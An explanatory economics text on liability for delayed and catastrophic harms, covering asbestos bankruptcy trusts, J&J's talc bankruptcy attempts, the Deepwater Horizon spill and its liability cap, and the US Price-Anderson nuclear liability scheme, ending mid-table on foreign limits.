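Accounting rules partly explain when Manville filed for bankruptcy. For decades, future asbestos claims were too uncertain for the company to record, so the liability barely appeared in its accounts. Then a forecast that Manville commissioned made the claims certain enough to record. Recording the full amount would have suddenly wiped out the company's net worth and put it in breach of its loan agreements.

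The bankruptcy court faced an unusual difficulty, because most of the people with a claim on Manville were not yet ill. If it paid present claimants in full, nothing would remain for those who fell ill in 1995 or 2010. The solution was a trust, which began work in 1988 and became the model for later cases:

1. The company gives the trust cash, insurance proceeds and shares in itself.
2. The court orders everyone with an asbestos claim, including people who will fall ill in the future, to claim from the trust and never from the company.
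3. The trust pays each claimant a percentage of a set value for the disease.
4. The company carries on in business, free of asbestos claims.

Manville's trust received half of the company's common stock, with a right to more, so people who held shares in 1982 lost most of their stake, but earlier shareholders kept the dividends they had collected in the 1940s and 1950s. The trust ran short of cash within two years. After a reorganization in 1995, it paid 10 percent of a claim's set value, and in 2001 it cut this to 5 percent.

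Congress wrote the arrangement into bankruptcy law in 1994, for asbestos cases only. At least 75 percent of voting claimants must approve, and the court must appoint someone to represent future victims. Many manufacturers followed Manville into bankruptcy, and White counts 85 corporations that filed because of asbestos.

As the original manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers sued companies less closely connected to the product, much as patients with failed jaw implants had sued DuPont. White reports that by the beginning of 2001, 600,000 people had sued more than 6,000 defendants, at a cost of $54 billion. By the end of 2002, the totals were about 730,000 people, at least 8,400 defendants and insurers, and $70 billion, according to *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, a study by Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005) for the research organization RAND. Most of the growth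 in claims during the 1990s came from people with conditions other than cancer, which raised fears that the money would run out before the most seriously ill people filed claims.

| Where the money went | Share | Approximate amount through 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 42% | $29 billion |
| Defense costs | 31% | $22 billion |
| Claimants' lawyers and related costs | 27% | $19 billion |

The shares are from Claims Journal's *Rand Study* (2005). Claimants received an average of about $40,000 each from all defendants combined. The high legal costs reduce compensation but do not weaken deterrence, because a company has the same reason to avoid losing a dollar whoever receives it. Deterrence failed because most of the money was paid decades after the decisions that caused the disease, and often by companies that had not made those decisions.

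### The Texas two-step

Manville put the whole company into bankruptcy, which is painful for shareholders and managers. More recently, some profitable companies have tried to get the benefits of a trust without going bankrupt themselves. Texas law lets a company split in two and choose which half takes which assets and debts. In a "Texas two-step", the company puts its lawsuits into one new unit and its business into the other. The unit with the lawsuits then files for bankruptcy, which normally halts the suits against it, and the company asks the court to halt those against the parent as well. Georgia-Pacific, a paper and building products company, did this with its asbestos claims in 2017. In 2025 a federal appeals court refused to end the bankruptcy case, almost eight years after the filing stopped claimants from going to trial.

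Johnson & Johnson (J&J) is the best-known example. Tens of thousands of people claim that its talc-based baby powder gave them cancer, and many allege that the talc contained asbestos. J&J denies this. In 2018 a jury awarded billions of dollars to 22 women, although courts later reduced the award. In October 2021 J&J divided its American consumer business and put the talc claims in a new unit, LTL Management, which then filed for bankruptcy.

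| Attempt | Filed or announced | Offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL Management | October 2021 | $2 billion at first | Appeals court ordered dismissal, January 2023 |
| LTL Management again | April 2023 | $8.9 billion over 25 years | Dismissed, July 2023 |
| Red River Talc | September 2024 | About $9 billion | Court rejected the plan, March 2025 |
| Settlement outside bankruptcy | July 2026 | $5.5 billion, with no cap | Depends on 95 percent of claimants joining |

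The first attempt failed because J&J had promised to back LTL with up to about $60 billion, partly to show that it was not cheating claimants. The appeals court held that a company with that much money behind it was not in financial distress and so could not use bankruptcy. J&J refiled with a weaker promise, and a judge dismissed that case too. If a parent leaves the new unit with plenty of money, the unit may therefore not count as distressed, but leaving it with little invites the accusation that the parent moved assets out of victims' reach. Courts in other regions apply a looser test, which is one reason companies choose carefully where to file.

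In its third attempt, J&J asked claimants to vote on a plan before another new unit, Red River Talc, filed for bankruptcy in Texas. The judge found serious problems with the vote and with the plan's protection for other companies. ABC News' *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement to end marathon legal fight* (2026) reports that J&J decided not to appeal. The company went back to fighting the claims in the ordinary courts.

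J&J usually did well there, but in October 2025 a California jury awarded $966 million to the family of one woman, the largest verdict for a single user in the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *J&J to Pay $5.5 Billion to Settle Talc-Related Cancer Claims* (2026). On July 22, 2026, a federal magistrate judge questioned whether any of about 69,000 plaintiffs could prove that talc had caused her own ovarian cancer. Claims Journal's *Judge Casts Doubt on 69,000 Cases Alleging J&J Talc Caused Cancer* (2026) reports that two of the plaintiffs' experts had testified that they could not completely rule out other causes. Five days after the judge raised these doubts, J&J announced the settlement, which covers about 76,000 ovarian cancer claims and averages roughly $72,000 per claim.

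The settlement looks cheaper than the bankruptcy plans, but it covers fewer people. Insurance Journal's *Johnson & Johnson Announces $5.5 Billion Settlement of Talc Lawsuits* (2026) reports that it excludes anyone who sues in the future, and that a lawyer who helped negotiate it said J&J could end up paying $7 billion or more. Claimants would be paid within 18 months, whereas the bankruptcy plan would have spread payments over more than a decade. J&J had already settled about 95 percent of the mesothelioma lawsuits separately. Others have gone to trial, including one in which a Massachusetts jury found that J&J owed $1.9 million for causing a former talc user's mesothelioma, though not the user's death, as Law360's *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict Over Talc User's Cancer* reports.

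J&J was never judgment-proof, since its sales of more than $85 billion a year meant it could pay every plausible award. It also offered far more than a firm trying to use an empty subsidiary to avoid paying would. It sought a single payment through bankruptcy that would also bind people who had not yet fallen ill. The attempts failed, but they kept most of the lawsuits on hold for more than three years. The case is also hard to interpret because the science is disputed. If J&J is right about talc, it was trying to end weak claims, and if the plaintiffs are right, it was trying to limit what it paid for a real harm. In either case, J&J was deciding how to pay claims over powder that customers had already used.

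### Moving dangerous work into small firms

Firms use a two-step after the harm has occurred, but a company that foresees a latent hazard can separate itself from the work in advance. For example, it might hire a small contractor to clean its chemical tanks instead of using its own employees. If the cleaners develop cancer 20 years later, the contractor may have closed long before.

Ringleb and Wiggins argued that changes in liability rules in the early 1970s gave large firms a reason to spin off hazardous tasks. They looked across the American economy and found that small corporations had multiplied fastest in the industries where workers faced the greatest long-term hazards, as their argument predicted. They estimated that avoiding liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980.

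That effect is very large, and liability is not the only possible cause. The federal workplace safety and environmental agencies both began work in the early 1970s. Their rules most affected the same hazardous industries, and small firms could expect fewer inspections. Large companies might also have hired contractors to avoid unions, or because specialists did the job for less money. Comparing industries removes trends that affected the whole economy equally, but it can't separate the effects of new liability from those of new regulation if both hit dangerous industries at the same time. A count of new firms also doesn't show that they took over work from large ones.

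Later evidence supports only part of this account. Alberini and Austin's spill study linked small firms to riskier work under strict liability, but found that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown in response. Dangerous work can move to small firms that already exist. This result doesn't quite contradict Ringleb and Wiggins, who expected liability avoidance to be worst for diseases that take decades to appear. A spill is usually obvious at once, while the small firm responsible is still there to be sued, so evidence from state spill laws doesn't test their prediction.

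Neither study shows whether workers were worse off, because a small contractor may specialize in the chemical and handle it better than the large company did.

### Buying unrelated businesses

*Growing Out of Trouble?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2011) provides the clearest evidence that companies notice a remote liability before anyone sues. It studies companies whose workers had already been exposed to a chemical when scientists newly identified it as a carcinogen. The news had little effect on a company's current cash flow, but it created a small chance of very large claims many years later. Gormley and Matsa describe the main fear as the chemical becoming "the next asbestos". Projections put the total asbestos liability for all defendants at $200 billion to $265 billion, and they acknowledge that most carcinogens were unlikely to cost close to that much.

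The study covers 121 chemicals and 2,209 affected firms between 1980 and 2006. Before the news, exposed firms resembled other firms in size, debt and growth. Within a few years they were about 10 percent larger than unexposed firms, according to a 2010 version of the paper. At least half of the growth came from acquisitions, and many of the acquired businesses were unrelated to the chemical. These tended to be large, with high and steady earnings. The exposed firms raised most of the money by issuing shares, so their debts fell slightly relative to their assets.

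Almost all of this growth happened at companies that a large claim might have ruined. Those at high risk of bankruptcy grew 38 to 48 percent more than similar firms without the new liability, while those at low risk did not grow at all. The judgment-proof problem implies that a weak firm that cares only about its shareholders should leave as little as possible for future victims to take. These firms did almost the opposite by acquiring more assets, which probably made any future victims more likely to be paid.

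Gormley and Matsa's explanation is that managers were protecting themselves. A shareholder with a diversified portfolio can tolerate the failure of one company, but its chief executive would lose a job and perhaps a fortune in shares. Several results fit this explanation:

- Exposed firms paid takeover premiums 13.7 percentage points higher than other buyers did, and their own shares did 1.3 percentage points worse when they announced the deals.
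- Growth was greatest where shareholders had the least control over managers. Total assets rose by almost 35 percent at firms with weak outside governance.
- It was also greater where senior managers owned more of the company and had more of their own wealth at risk.
- Chief executives who expanded their firms substantially were less likely to lose their jobs later.

Firms where shareholders had more control paid out more money to them instead of expanding, as the factory owner did in the earlier example. Gormley and Matsa point out that this benefits investors because future claims can't reach money that has left the company. The companies that served their shareholders best therefore left less for sick workers than those whose managers wasted shareholders' money on acquisitions.

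Even if nobody could sue it, a company might look for a new line of business because news that a chemical causes cancer may bring tighter regulation and drive away customers. This would explain some of the diversification, but it fits less well with the finding that only financially weak firms grew.

This is strong evidence that some firms take a remote liability into account, since a small chance of ruin decades away changed what they bought and how they financed it. We learn little from it about safety, because the growth figures don't show whether the companies improved ventilation or replaced the chemical, and no precaution could undo past exposure. A firm can always respond to the claims it expects from past exposure by rearranging its finances, but it has to change how it works to reduce claims from future exposure.

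### What happened to prevention

American use of asbestos peaked at about 800,000 metric tons in 1973, the year of *Borel*, and had fallen by more than half by 1980, according to the US Geological Survey. Liability probably contributed, because every ton sold now added to future claims. But the federal government had also set its first limit on asbestos dust in workplaces in 1971 and banned most sprayed asbestos insulation in 1973, and customers had learned of the danger, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to lawsuits. The fall came too late for the people who had worked with asbestos in the shipyards of the 1940s, many of whom fell ill in the 1970s and 1980s.

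J&J stopped selling talc-based baby powder in the United States in 2020 and worldwide in 2023, and switched to cornstarch in the US. Johnson & Johnson (2026) describes the global withdrawal as a commercial decision, part of a review of its products, but tens of thousands of lawsuits very likely played a part. Liability should encourage this kind of substitution if the original product is harmful, but J&J made the change after years of litigation and more than a century of selling the powder.

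Better evidence on prevention comes from contaminated land, where, as with latent disease, liability may arise long after the profits. Buyers of polluted sites in the United States used to risk liability for the previous owner's contamination. They stayed away or demanded large discounts, so a factory owner could find land almost impossible to sell. The Brownfields Act of 2002 exempted purchasers from liability for past contamination if they investigated the site before buying it and took reasonable care afterwards.

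Using difference-in-differences, Chen (2025), in *Redeploying dirty assets*, estimates that a reform that reduced liability also reduced toxic emissions and the risk of bankruptcy, and raised the value of firms that owned the affected land. The reduction in emissions came from firms with weaker finances and fewer assets. By contrast, Akey and Appel found that pollution increased when parent companies gained protection from liability.

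Chen's explanation is that the law made existing owners richer. A struggling company whose land is worthless has little to lose from another spill, but it has more to lose once it can sell the land. The same theory explains the effects of both legal changes by how much the polluter itself stands to lose. The ruling on parent companies reduced that amount, and the Brownfields Act increased it. Liability that follows a site to every new owner can therefore give the polluter less reason to be careful, because it destroys the value of assets the polluter would otherwise want to protect.

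Selling a polluting plant does not bring the same benefit. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied companies that sold such plants under environmental pressure. The buyers faced less of that pressure and were often already the sellers' suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners. Pollution did not fall after the sales, but the sellers' environmental ratings improved and their compliance costs fell. Chen's result depends on owners having land they could sell and behaving differently once it had value. The reform Chen studied also protected buyers only from liability for existing contamination, and they remained liable for any they added.

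## Did Deepwater Horizon change how oil companies drill and ship?

The harm from an oil spill is visible within hours rather than after 30 years, and the company responsible is usually still in business. Two American spills are therefore a better test than asbestos of how companies respond to a large liability. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil, and Congress rewrote the law on who pays for spills. In April 2010 the Macondo well blew out beneath the *Deepwater Horizon*, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and releasing more than 130 million gallons of oil.

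Oil companies changed a good deal after both accidents. Tankers spilled far less oil in the 1990s than in the 1980s, and offshore operators now have well-capping equipment that did not exist in 2010. It is harder to tell how much of this was due to liability, because new regulation arrived at the same time. The liability rules hardly changed after 2010.

### The rules before 2010

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 imposes strict liability on whoever runs a tanker or an offshore well. When the law was new, the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* explained that an offshore operator had to pay the full cleanup cost plus up to $75 million in other damages. Those damages include lost fishing income and harm to wildlife.

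The cap has large exceptions. It does not apply if the operator or a contractor caused the spill through gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule. It also does not limit fines or claims under state law. A company planning for the worst could not rely on it, since a blowout that does billions of dollars of damage will often involve a broken rule.

Operators in federal waters had to show that they could pay $35 million, or up to $150 million for the wells that could spill the most. Even $150 million is about a quarter of 1 percent of what the Macondo disaster eventually cost BP, which operated the well.

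For tankers, the Act raised the federal liability limit from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton of ship, with a minimum of $10 million. It also let states set their own rules. All 23 coastal states did, and 20 set no limit. The Act required new tankers to have double hulls and barred most single-hulled ones from American waters in stages between 1995 and 2015.

### What tanker owners did after *Exxon Valdez*

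*Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks 2002) found that the 20 or so largest oil companies, known as the majors, carried 28.8 percent of the crude oil shipped between American ports in 1989 and 62.2 percent in 1990. Their share stayed at about two-thirds until the data ended in 1996. Shipping companies had predicted the opposite. They warned Congress that unlimited liability would drive responsible owners away and leave American oil to rusty ships whose owners had nothing to lose. Shortly before, Ringleb and Wiggins had made a similar argument about hazardous work in general.

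Brooks explains this with a numerical example. An oil company can ship its oil itself or hire an independent shipowner with assets of 500. A voyage is worth 100 if nothing goes wrong, and an accident does 1,000 of harm. Careful operation costs 10 and leaves a 1 percent chance of an accident, while careless operation costs 2 and leaves a 2 percent chance. An oil company that uses its own ship does best by taking care, and makes 79 on average. The independent can pay for only half the harm, so it does best by being careless, and the two companies together make 86 on average. Hiring the independent is more profitable because the victims bear the other half of the harm.

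The oil company does better to use its own ship and take care if there is more than a 70 percent chance that a court will make it pay whatever the independent cannot. If the harm doubles to 2,000, the threshold falls to 57 percent. A bigger liability can therefore bring dangerous work back inside the large firm if the firm has a real chance of having to pay for its contractor's accidents and cannot easily check how careful the contractor is. Several states had made the owner of the oil liable as well as the owner of the ship. Wood, in *An Investigation of Liability and the Oil Tanker Market*, found that the majors' own tankers were more likely than other tankers to call at ports with such a rule, which supports this explanation.

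To check for other causes, Brooks compared the United States with Britain, where the law did not change in 1990. The majors' domestic tanker shipments of crude rose 12 percent in Britain that year and 114 percent in the United States. But the American jump is suspiciously sudden, since President Bush didn't sign the Act until August 1990. The majors' share of American tanker capacity also barely moved between 1989 and 1991, and didn't reach 42 percent until 1996. Oil companies could have operated chartered ships or acted in anticipation of the law, but part of the jump may also reflect a change in who was recorded as the operator.

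Other responses were less reassuring. Exxon moved its tankers into a subsidiary called SeaRiver, though it denied doing so to avoid liability, and Texaco took its name off its fleet. Ashland, Marathon and Amoco sold ships or left the business. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) concluded that independent owners' share of the fleet trading to the United States had grown, largely because some major oil companies wanted to avoid liability.

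This may be consistent with Brooks, whose main figures cover voyages between American ports, because the National Research Council studied a fleet that also brought in imports. A company shipping its own Alaskan crude to its own refinery in California owns the oil throughout, whereas a refiner importing oil can let someone else own it until it arrives. So the law may have led companies to keep control of shipping where they could not escape the risk and to give it up where they could.

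### Fewer spills from tankers

Tankers and tank barges spilled less oil in American waters after 1990, whoever owned them. According to the Coast Guard figures that Brooks reproduces, they spilled at least 1.9 million gallons in every year from 1980 to 1990, and less than 1.4 million in every year from 1991 to 1996. The number of spills fell more slowly, from 704 in 1989 to 435 in 1996, and it had already fallen by almost half during the 1980s.

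The National Research Council attributed the improvement to several causes, including owners' greater awareness of what a spill would cost, stricter inspections by ports and customers, and the Act's liability rules. Double hulls can't explain the improvement in the first five years, because no single-hulled ships had to be retired until 1995 and only 10 percent of the world's tankers had double hulls in 1994.

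Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, tried to separate the causes statistically, using data from 1976 to 2004 and controlling for the amount of oil shipped, the number and size of tankers, and the oil price. They estimated that the Act's provisions other than double hulls cut spills of more than 10,000 gallons by about 63 percent, and their figures imply a drop of about 45 percent for spills above 1,000 gallons. Double hulls seemed to reduce spills further, but for the larger spills this effect disappeared in quarterly data.

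The 63 percent estimate covers every lasting change that began in 1991, including inspections, audits and emergency plans as well as liability. Homan and Steiner had no comparison group of tankers outside the Act's reach. Some companies did go further than the rules required. Most barge operators had fitted double hulls well before their deadlines, according to WorkBoat's *Shipper support was key to OPA 90's success*. Liability is a plausible reason, but so is pressure from their customers, oil companies that feared liability themselves.

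### The decisions on the Macondo well

Offshore drilling had no disaster comparable to the *Exxon Valdez* spill until 2010. BP owned 65 percent of the Macondo well and made the main decisions. It leased the rig and most of its crew from Transocean, the world's largest offshore drilling contractor, and hired Halliburton to cement the well. By April 20 the crew had finished drilling and was sealing the well so that another rig could come later to produce the oil. The cement at the bottom failed, and gas reached the rig and exploded.

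President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate the spill. It listed nine decisions that had increased the risk. Each had a safer alternative, and seven saved time.

- BP had planned to use only six centralizers, which hold the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. After a warning from Halliburton it sent for 15 more, but its engineers thought they were the wrong type and did not wait for others.
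- Halliburton pumped the cement before it had test results showing that the mixture was stable, and BP did not insist on seeing them.
- BP sent home the specialists who could have tested the cement once it was in place.
- BP told the crew to replace heavy drilling fluid, whose weight held back the oil and gas, with much lighter seawater before setting a second plug. The plug was to go 3,300 feet below the seabed. A BP specialist had recommended 1,300 feet, and federal rules normally allowed no more than 1,000.
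- The pressure test on the night of the accident gave troubling results. The crew and BP's managers on the rig accepted it anyway, without running more tests or calling the engineers on shore.

The rig and its crew cost BP about $1 million a day. The accident cost about $65 billion, so a day's delay was worth paying for if it lowered the probability of a blowout by more than 1 in 65,000. The engineers didn't have the $65 billion figure, but the response and clean-up alone cost over $14 billion, and the law had never capped clean-up costs. Even if the $75 million liability cap had protected BP from everything else, a day's delay would have been worthwhile if it lowered the probability by 1 in 14,000.

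BP was also worth roughly $180 billion at the time. Neither the cap nor the judgment-proof problem therefore explains what its engineers did. The National Commission could not say whether anyone had knowingly chosen a riskier method because it was cheaper. It found no formal system for checking that a quicker method was equally safe, and apparently nobody analyzed the risks of any of the nine decisions. The sealing procedure changed repeatedly in the final week without a formal review. BP had a great deal to lose, but its staff did not consider that possible loss when they chose between procedures.

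In December 2009, gas entered one of Transocean's North Sea wells after a successful pressure test, in circumstances very similar to those at Macondo. The crew closed the well in time, but the company lost 11 days of work and more than £5 million. Transocean prepared a presentation on the lessons and, six days before Macondo blew out, sent an advisory to some North Sea rigs. By its own account, neither reached the *Deepwater Horizon*.

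Transocean tied part of its executives' pay to safety, measured by how often workers were injured and how serious the injuries could have been. Bonuses based on these measures reward executives for preventing falls and crushed fingers, but the measures give little information about the risk of a blowout. Transocean used them to call 2010, the year of the explosion, the best year in its history, and paid its executives most of the safety bonus. The executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families after a public outcry. BP had already seen the same problem with injury measures at its Texas City refinery. Yet on the day of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP managers were visiting the rig partly to celebrate seven years without a serious injury.

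### Who paid

BP waived the liability cap within weeks, and a federal judge later found it grossly negligent, a finding that would have removed the cap anyway. The judge assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton. BP's payments included $4 billion to settle criminal charges and $20.8 billion to settle with the federal government and five states.

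| Company | Role | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| BP | Operator, owned 65% of the well | $65 billion |
| Anadarko | Owned 25% | $4.2 billion |
| Mitsui's subsidiary MOEX | Owned 10% | $1.2 billion |
| Transocean | Owned and crewed the rig | $1.6 billion |
| Halliburton | Cemented the well | $1.1 billion |
| Cameron | Made the blowout preventer, the valves meant to close the well | $0.25 billion |

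BP's shares lost more than half their value in ten weeks, but the company sold tens of billions of dollars of assets and survived. BP is a rare case of a company that caused a catastrophe and was able to pay for most of it.

Transocean bore almost a third of the blame but paid only about 2.5 percent as much as BP. It had first asked a court to limit its liability to about $27 million, under an 1851 law that ties a shipowner's liability to the value of the ship after the accident. But it paid so little mainly because BP had agreed by contract to cover claims against it for oil escaping from the well. The judge enforced most of that agreement, though not for fines or punitive damages. Such contracts were normal in the industry. They simplify claims by making one company responsible, but the company running the rig then stands to lose much less than the harm it can cause.

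### Offshore drilling after 2010

The clearest improvement is in containment. BP needed 87 days to stop the leak, partly because no one had equipment ready to cap a well in such deep water. Companies had faced unlimited clean-up costs since 1990, yet the National Commission found that they fought the spill with the same tools used on the Alaska spill 21 years earlier, such as floating barriers and skimmers. This is strong evidence that the industry had not accounted for this liability.

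In July 2010 ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed $1 billion to a new Marine Well Containment Company, which keeps capping equipment ready for use in the Gulf. Smaller operators formed a similar group with Helix, a contractor. As with the lifeboats in the earlier example, a firm that would be bankrupted by a spill has no reason to buy this equipment. The four majors could afford to clean up a spill and had just seen what one cost. But they also needed to persuade the government, which had halted deepwater drilling in May, to let them resume. In November the regulator refused new deepwater permits to any operator without access to such equipment. Liability may explain why the majors moved first, but the permit rule better explains why the other operators followed.

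The other reforms were mostly regulatory. From 2011 each offshore operator had to run a safety management system, including equipment checks and procedures for changes of plan, and have it audited every three years. Such systems had been voluntary, and some operators had none. A 2016 rule tightened the requirements for blowout preventers. The first Trump administration relaxed parts of it in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of them in 2023. The industry also founded the Center for Offshore Safety, which trains auditors and collects accident data from its members.

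It is much less clear that accidents became rarer. The table shows every second year from 2011. The incident and platform counts come from the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023), and the last column divides incidents by platforms.

| Year | Losses of well control | Fires | Gulf platforms in January | Fires per 100 platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
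| 2011 | 5 | 106 | 3,367 | 3.1 |
| 2013 | 9 | 109 | 2,819 | 3.9 |
| 2015 | 3 | 92 | 2,431 | 3.8 |
| 2017 | 0 | 71 | 2,110 | 3.4 |
| 2019 | 2 | 84 | 1,870 | 4.5 |
| 2021 | 4 | 117 | 1,748 | 6.7 |

Losses of well control, the events most like Macondo, fell to zero in 2017 and then rose again. Per hour of drilling work, the 2021 rate was almost twice the 2013 peak. But with about three events a year, neither the fall nor the rise is strong evidence of a change in safety. The increase in fires may partly reflect more reporting, because in 2019 the regulator clarified that even soot or a burning smell could count as a fire.

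Inspectors found fewer violations per inspection of well operations over the decade, but enforcement also varies with who is president. The most direct measure of care is the share of planned critical maintenance that operators complete on time. Operators that volunteered data to the Center for Offshore Safety completed 89 percent on time in 2021, and the worst of them completed 72 percent. Operators that did not volunteer may well do worse. According to the National Academies, operators also left more than 40 percent of safety-valve failures in 2020 unreported to a confidential database, although the law required them to report.

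Drilling in deeper water complicates comparisons of accident rates over time. Muehlenbachs, Cohen and Gerarden studied incidents that companies reported on Gulf platforms between 1996 and 2010 in *The impact of water depth on safety and environmental performance* (2013). They found that each extra 100 feet of water made an incident about 8.5 percent more likely, after allowing for a platform's age and output. If companies move into deeper water and their accident rate stays the same, they may therefore have become more careful. But the data stop in the year of the spill, so the study doesn't test whether companies became more careful afterward.

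No study has separated the effects of liability and regulation offshore as cleanly as Akey and Appel did for parent companies. Every operator in the Gulf saw BP's bill at the same time, and nearly all came under the new rules together. The audits offer a weak comparison. Deepwater operators averaged 5 deficiencies in their safety systems, and shallow-water operators averaged 11. The theory predicts this difference because deepwater operators are mostly multinationals with a lot to lose, but their newer equipment and more experienced safety staff could also explain it.

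### Old wells and weaker owners

Platforms in shallow water (less than 500 feet) were almost 38 years old on average at the start of 2022, and smaller companies tended to run them. Major oil companies had sold many of their declining fields to companies with less money, as they had onshore. Shallow-water wells have lower pressure than deepwater wells, so a blowout would probably do less damage, but someone has to pay to plug the wells and remove the platforms.

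Federal law gives the seller of an oil field a reason to care who buys it, because the government can bill earlier owners if the current one can't pay. Apache, an American oil company, sold its shallow-water Gulf fields to Fieldwood Energy in 2013. Fieldwood went bankrupt in 2018 and again in 2020, and Apache then had to record a liability of about $1.2 billion for wells it had not owned for eight years. In Brooks's account, a similar risk led the majors to use their own tankers. It evidently did not stop the oil field sales, perhaps because a seller can insist on a bond or a buyer less likely to default but can't foresee a collapse in oil prices.

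The government also holds bonds for these costs, separate from the assurance for spills. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the government held about $3.5 billion in supplemental bonds against expected costs of $40 billion to $70 billion. A rule issued that April required about $6.9 billion more, mainly from financially weaker companies, and stopped excusing companies because a previous owner was rich. Oil-producing states and industry groups sued. In May 2025 the Interior Department said it would rewrite the rule to free up money for drilling. Boomhower's results from Texas suggest that bonds for weak operators would have reduced the number of abandoned wells.

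### Should Congress lift the cap?

The damages cap is still in place. In July 2010 the House of Representatives passed a bill to abolish it, but the Senate did not. The regulator can raise the cap only in line with inflation, and any larger increase needs a new law, according to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Increase needed to keep pace with inflation*. The cap rose to about $134 million in January 2015, according to Offshore's *BOEM increases oil spill liability cap*, and to $137.7 million in 2018. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2023) raised it to $167.8 million from May 2023, still less than 0.3 percent of what Macondo cost BP.

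Supporters of lifting the cap argue that it leads companies to take too little care and drill too much, and leaves fishermen and hotel owners with losses they did not cause. Opponents argue that unlimited liability would leave only a few very large companies in the Gulf. In 2010 insurers offered at most roughly $1.5 billion of cover for one accident, so a smaller company could not have insured itself against an accident on the scale of Macondo. Without the cap, such companies would have to leave the Gulf or find a rich partner. By the end of 2021 only about 39 companies were producing oil and gas in federal waters, and losing more of them could weaken competition for drilling rights.

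The experience with tankers gives reason to doubt the more alarming forecasts. In 1990 shipowners threatened a boycott and their insurers threatened to withdraw cover. Brooks reports that nearly all the independent owners stayed and that charter rates were back to their earlier level by 1992. But the insurers only ever had to guarantee the federal limit, around $100 million or more for a large ship, rather than tens of billions.

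Lifting the cap alone would also do little about the companies that worry people most. An operator with $200 million can lose at most $200 million, whether the law caps damages at $168 million or not at all. A higher assurance requirement would affect it much more. Raising the cap matters mainly for larger companies, which already risk losing its protection if they or a contractor breaks a safety rule.

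Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, propose a way to make a company take into account harm that it could never pay for. One company, normally the operator, would be strictly liable up to the limit of its assets and insurance, and would pay an annual tax equal to the expected harm above that limit. Before drilling, it would have to show that it could pay a substantial amount. It could recover money from its partners by contract.

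The firm in the earlier example has $10 billion to lose and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $100 billion of harm. Its tax would be $90 million a year, a thousandth of the $90 billion it can't pay. If it bought the $30 million precaution that halves the risk, it would save $45 million in tax and $5 million in expected damages. That $50 million total equals society's gain and exceeds the cost of the precaution, so the firm would now buy it. The tax would also discourage the firm from drilling too much.

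All this depends on the government estimating the risk well and lowering the tax when a company becomes safer. If every deepwater well paid the same rate, the tax would reduce drilling but give no one a reason to drill more carefully. The government can check some precautions before drilling starts, such as the design of the blowout preventer. But at Macondo, engineers made several of the important decisions in the last week before the blowout in April, and an annual tax set in January would not have changed in response.

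## Are nuclear operators careless because their liability is capped?

If liability caps make firms careless, the effect should be visible in American nuclear power. Nuclear operators keep their cap however badly they behave, whereas an oil company loses the protection of the offshore cap if it or a contractor breaks a safety rule. After a nuclear accident, the whole industry would pay at most about $16 billion, and the company that caused it would pay only a small part of that.

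The safety record doesn't fit well with the idea that capped liability makes nuclear operators careless. American reactors broke down far less often in the decades after 1979, although the cap applied throughout, and the worst accident since Chernobyl happened to a Japanese company with unlimited liability. The cap probably weakens the incentive to prevent a meltdown, but most owners would lose more from the destruction of the plant than from compensation claims, and regulators and other operators also press them to prevent accidents.

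### How the American system works

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to persuade utilities and reactor makers to enter the business. In 2024 it extended the scheme for new reactors to the end of 2065, and existing reactors keep their cover for as long as they run. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains who would pay after an accident:

1. The plant's insurer pays the first $500 million. Every site must carry this much, which is the most that private insurers will sell.
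2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the next part of the bill equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same share as everyone else.
3. If that isn't enough, each owner can owe 5 percent more. This raises the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor and the total available to about $16.3 billion.
4. Beyond that, the industry owes nothing. Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

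Owners pay their shares only after an accident, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so paying the full sum would take almost seven years. No American accident has yet cost more than the private insurance covers. The largest payout followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator.

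Small reactors have much less coverage. A reactor below 100 megawatts does not contribute to the shared payments, and its total liability is capped at $560 million, the figure Congress chose in 1957. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of six small reactors in a single pool of water, which could operate with one policy of up to $74 million. The federal government would pay the rest, up to the $560 million limit.

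In return for the cap, owners accept all liability to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, give up most of their legal defenses, which amounts to strict liability. Victims also don't have to work out whether the operator, the reactor's designer or a parts supplier was at fault, because the operator's coverage pays for all of them. The drawback is that designers and suppliers have no liability of their own, much as Transocean had little to fear from oil claims that BP had agreed to pay.

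Some lenders doubt that this protection covers them. Japan had agreed to help fund a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, but the plan ran into trouble because Japanese lenders feared they might be liable for a meltdown, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). American officials had promised that they would not be, but only verbally. The lenders were taking a remote liability into account and wanted it removed before they put in any money.

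### Limits in other countries

Most nuclear countries in western Europe belong to the Paris Convention, a 1960 treaty that also makes the operator alone liable. Since 2022 it has required members to set the operator's liability at no less than €700 million. They may set a higher limit or, like Germany, no limit.

| Country | Limit on what the operator owes | Financial assurance |
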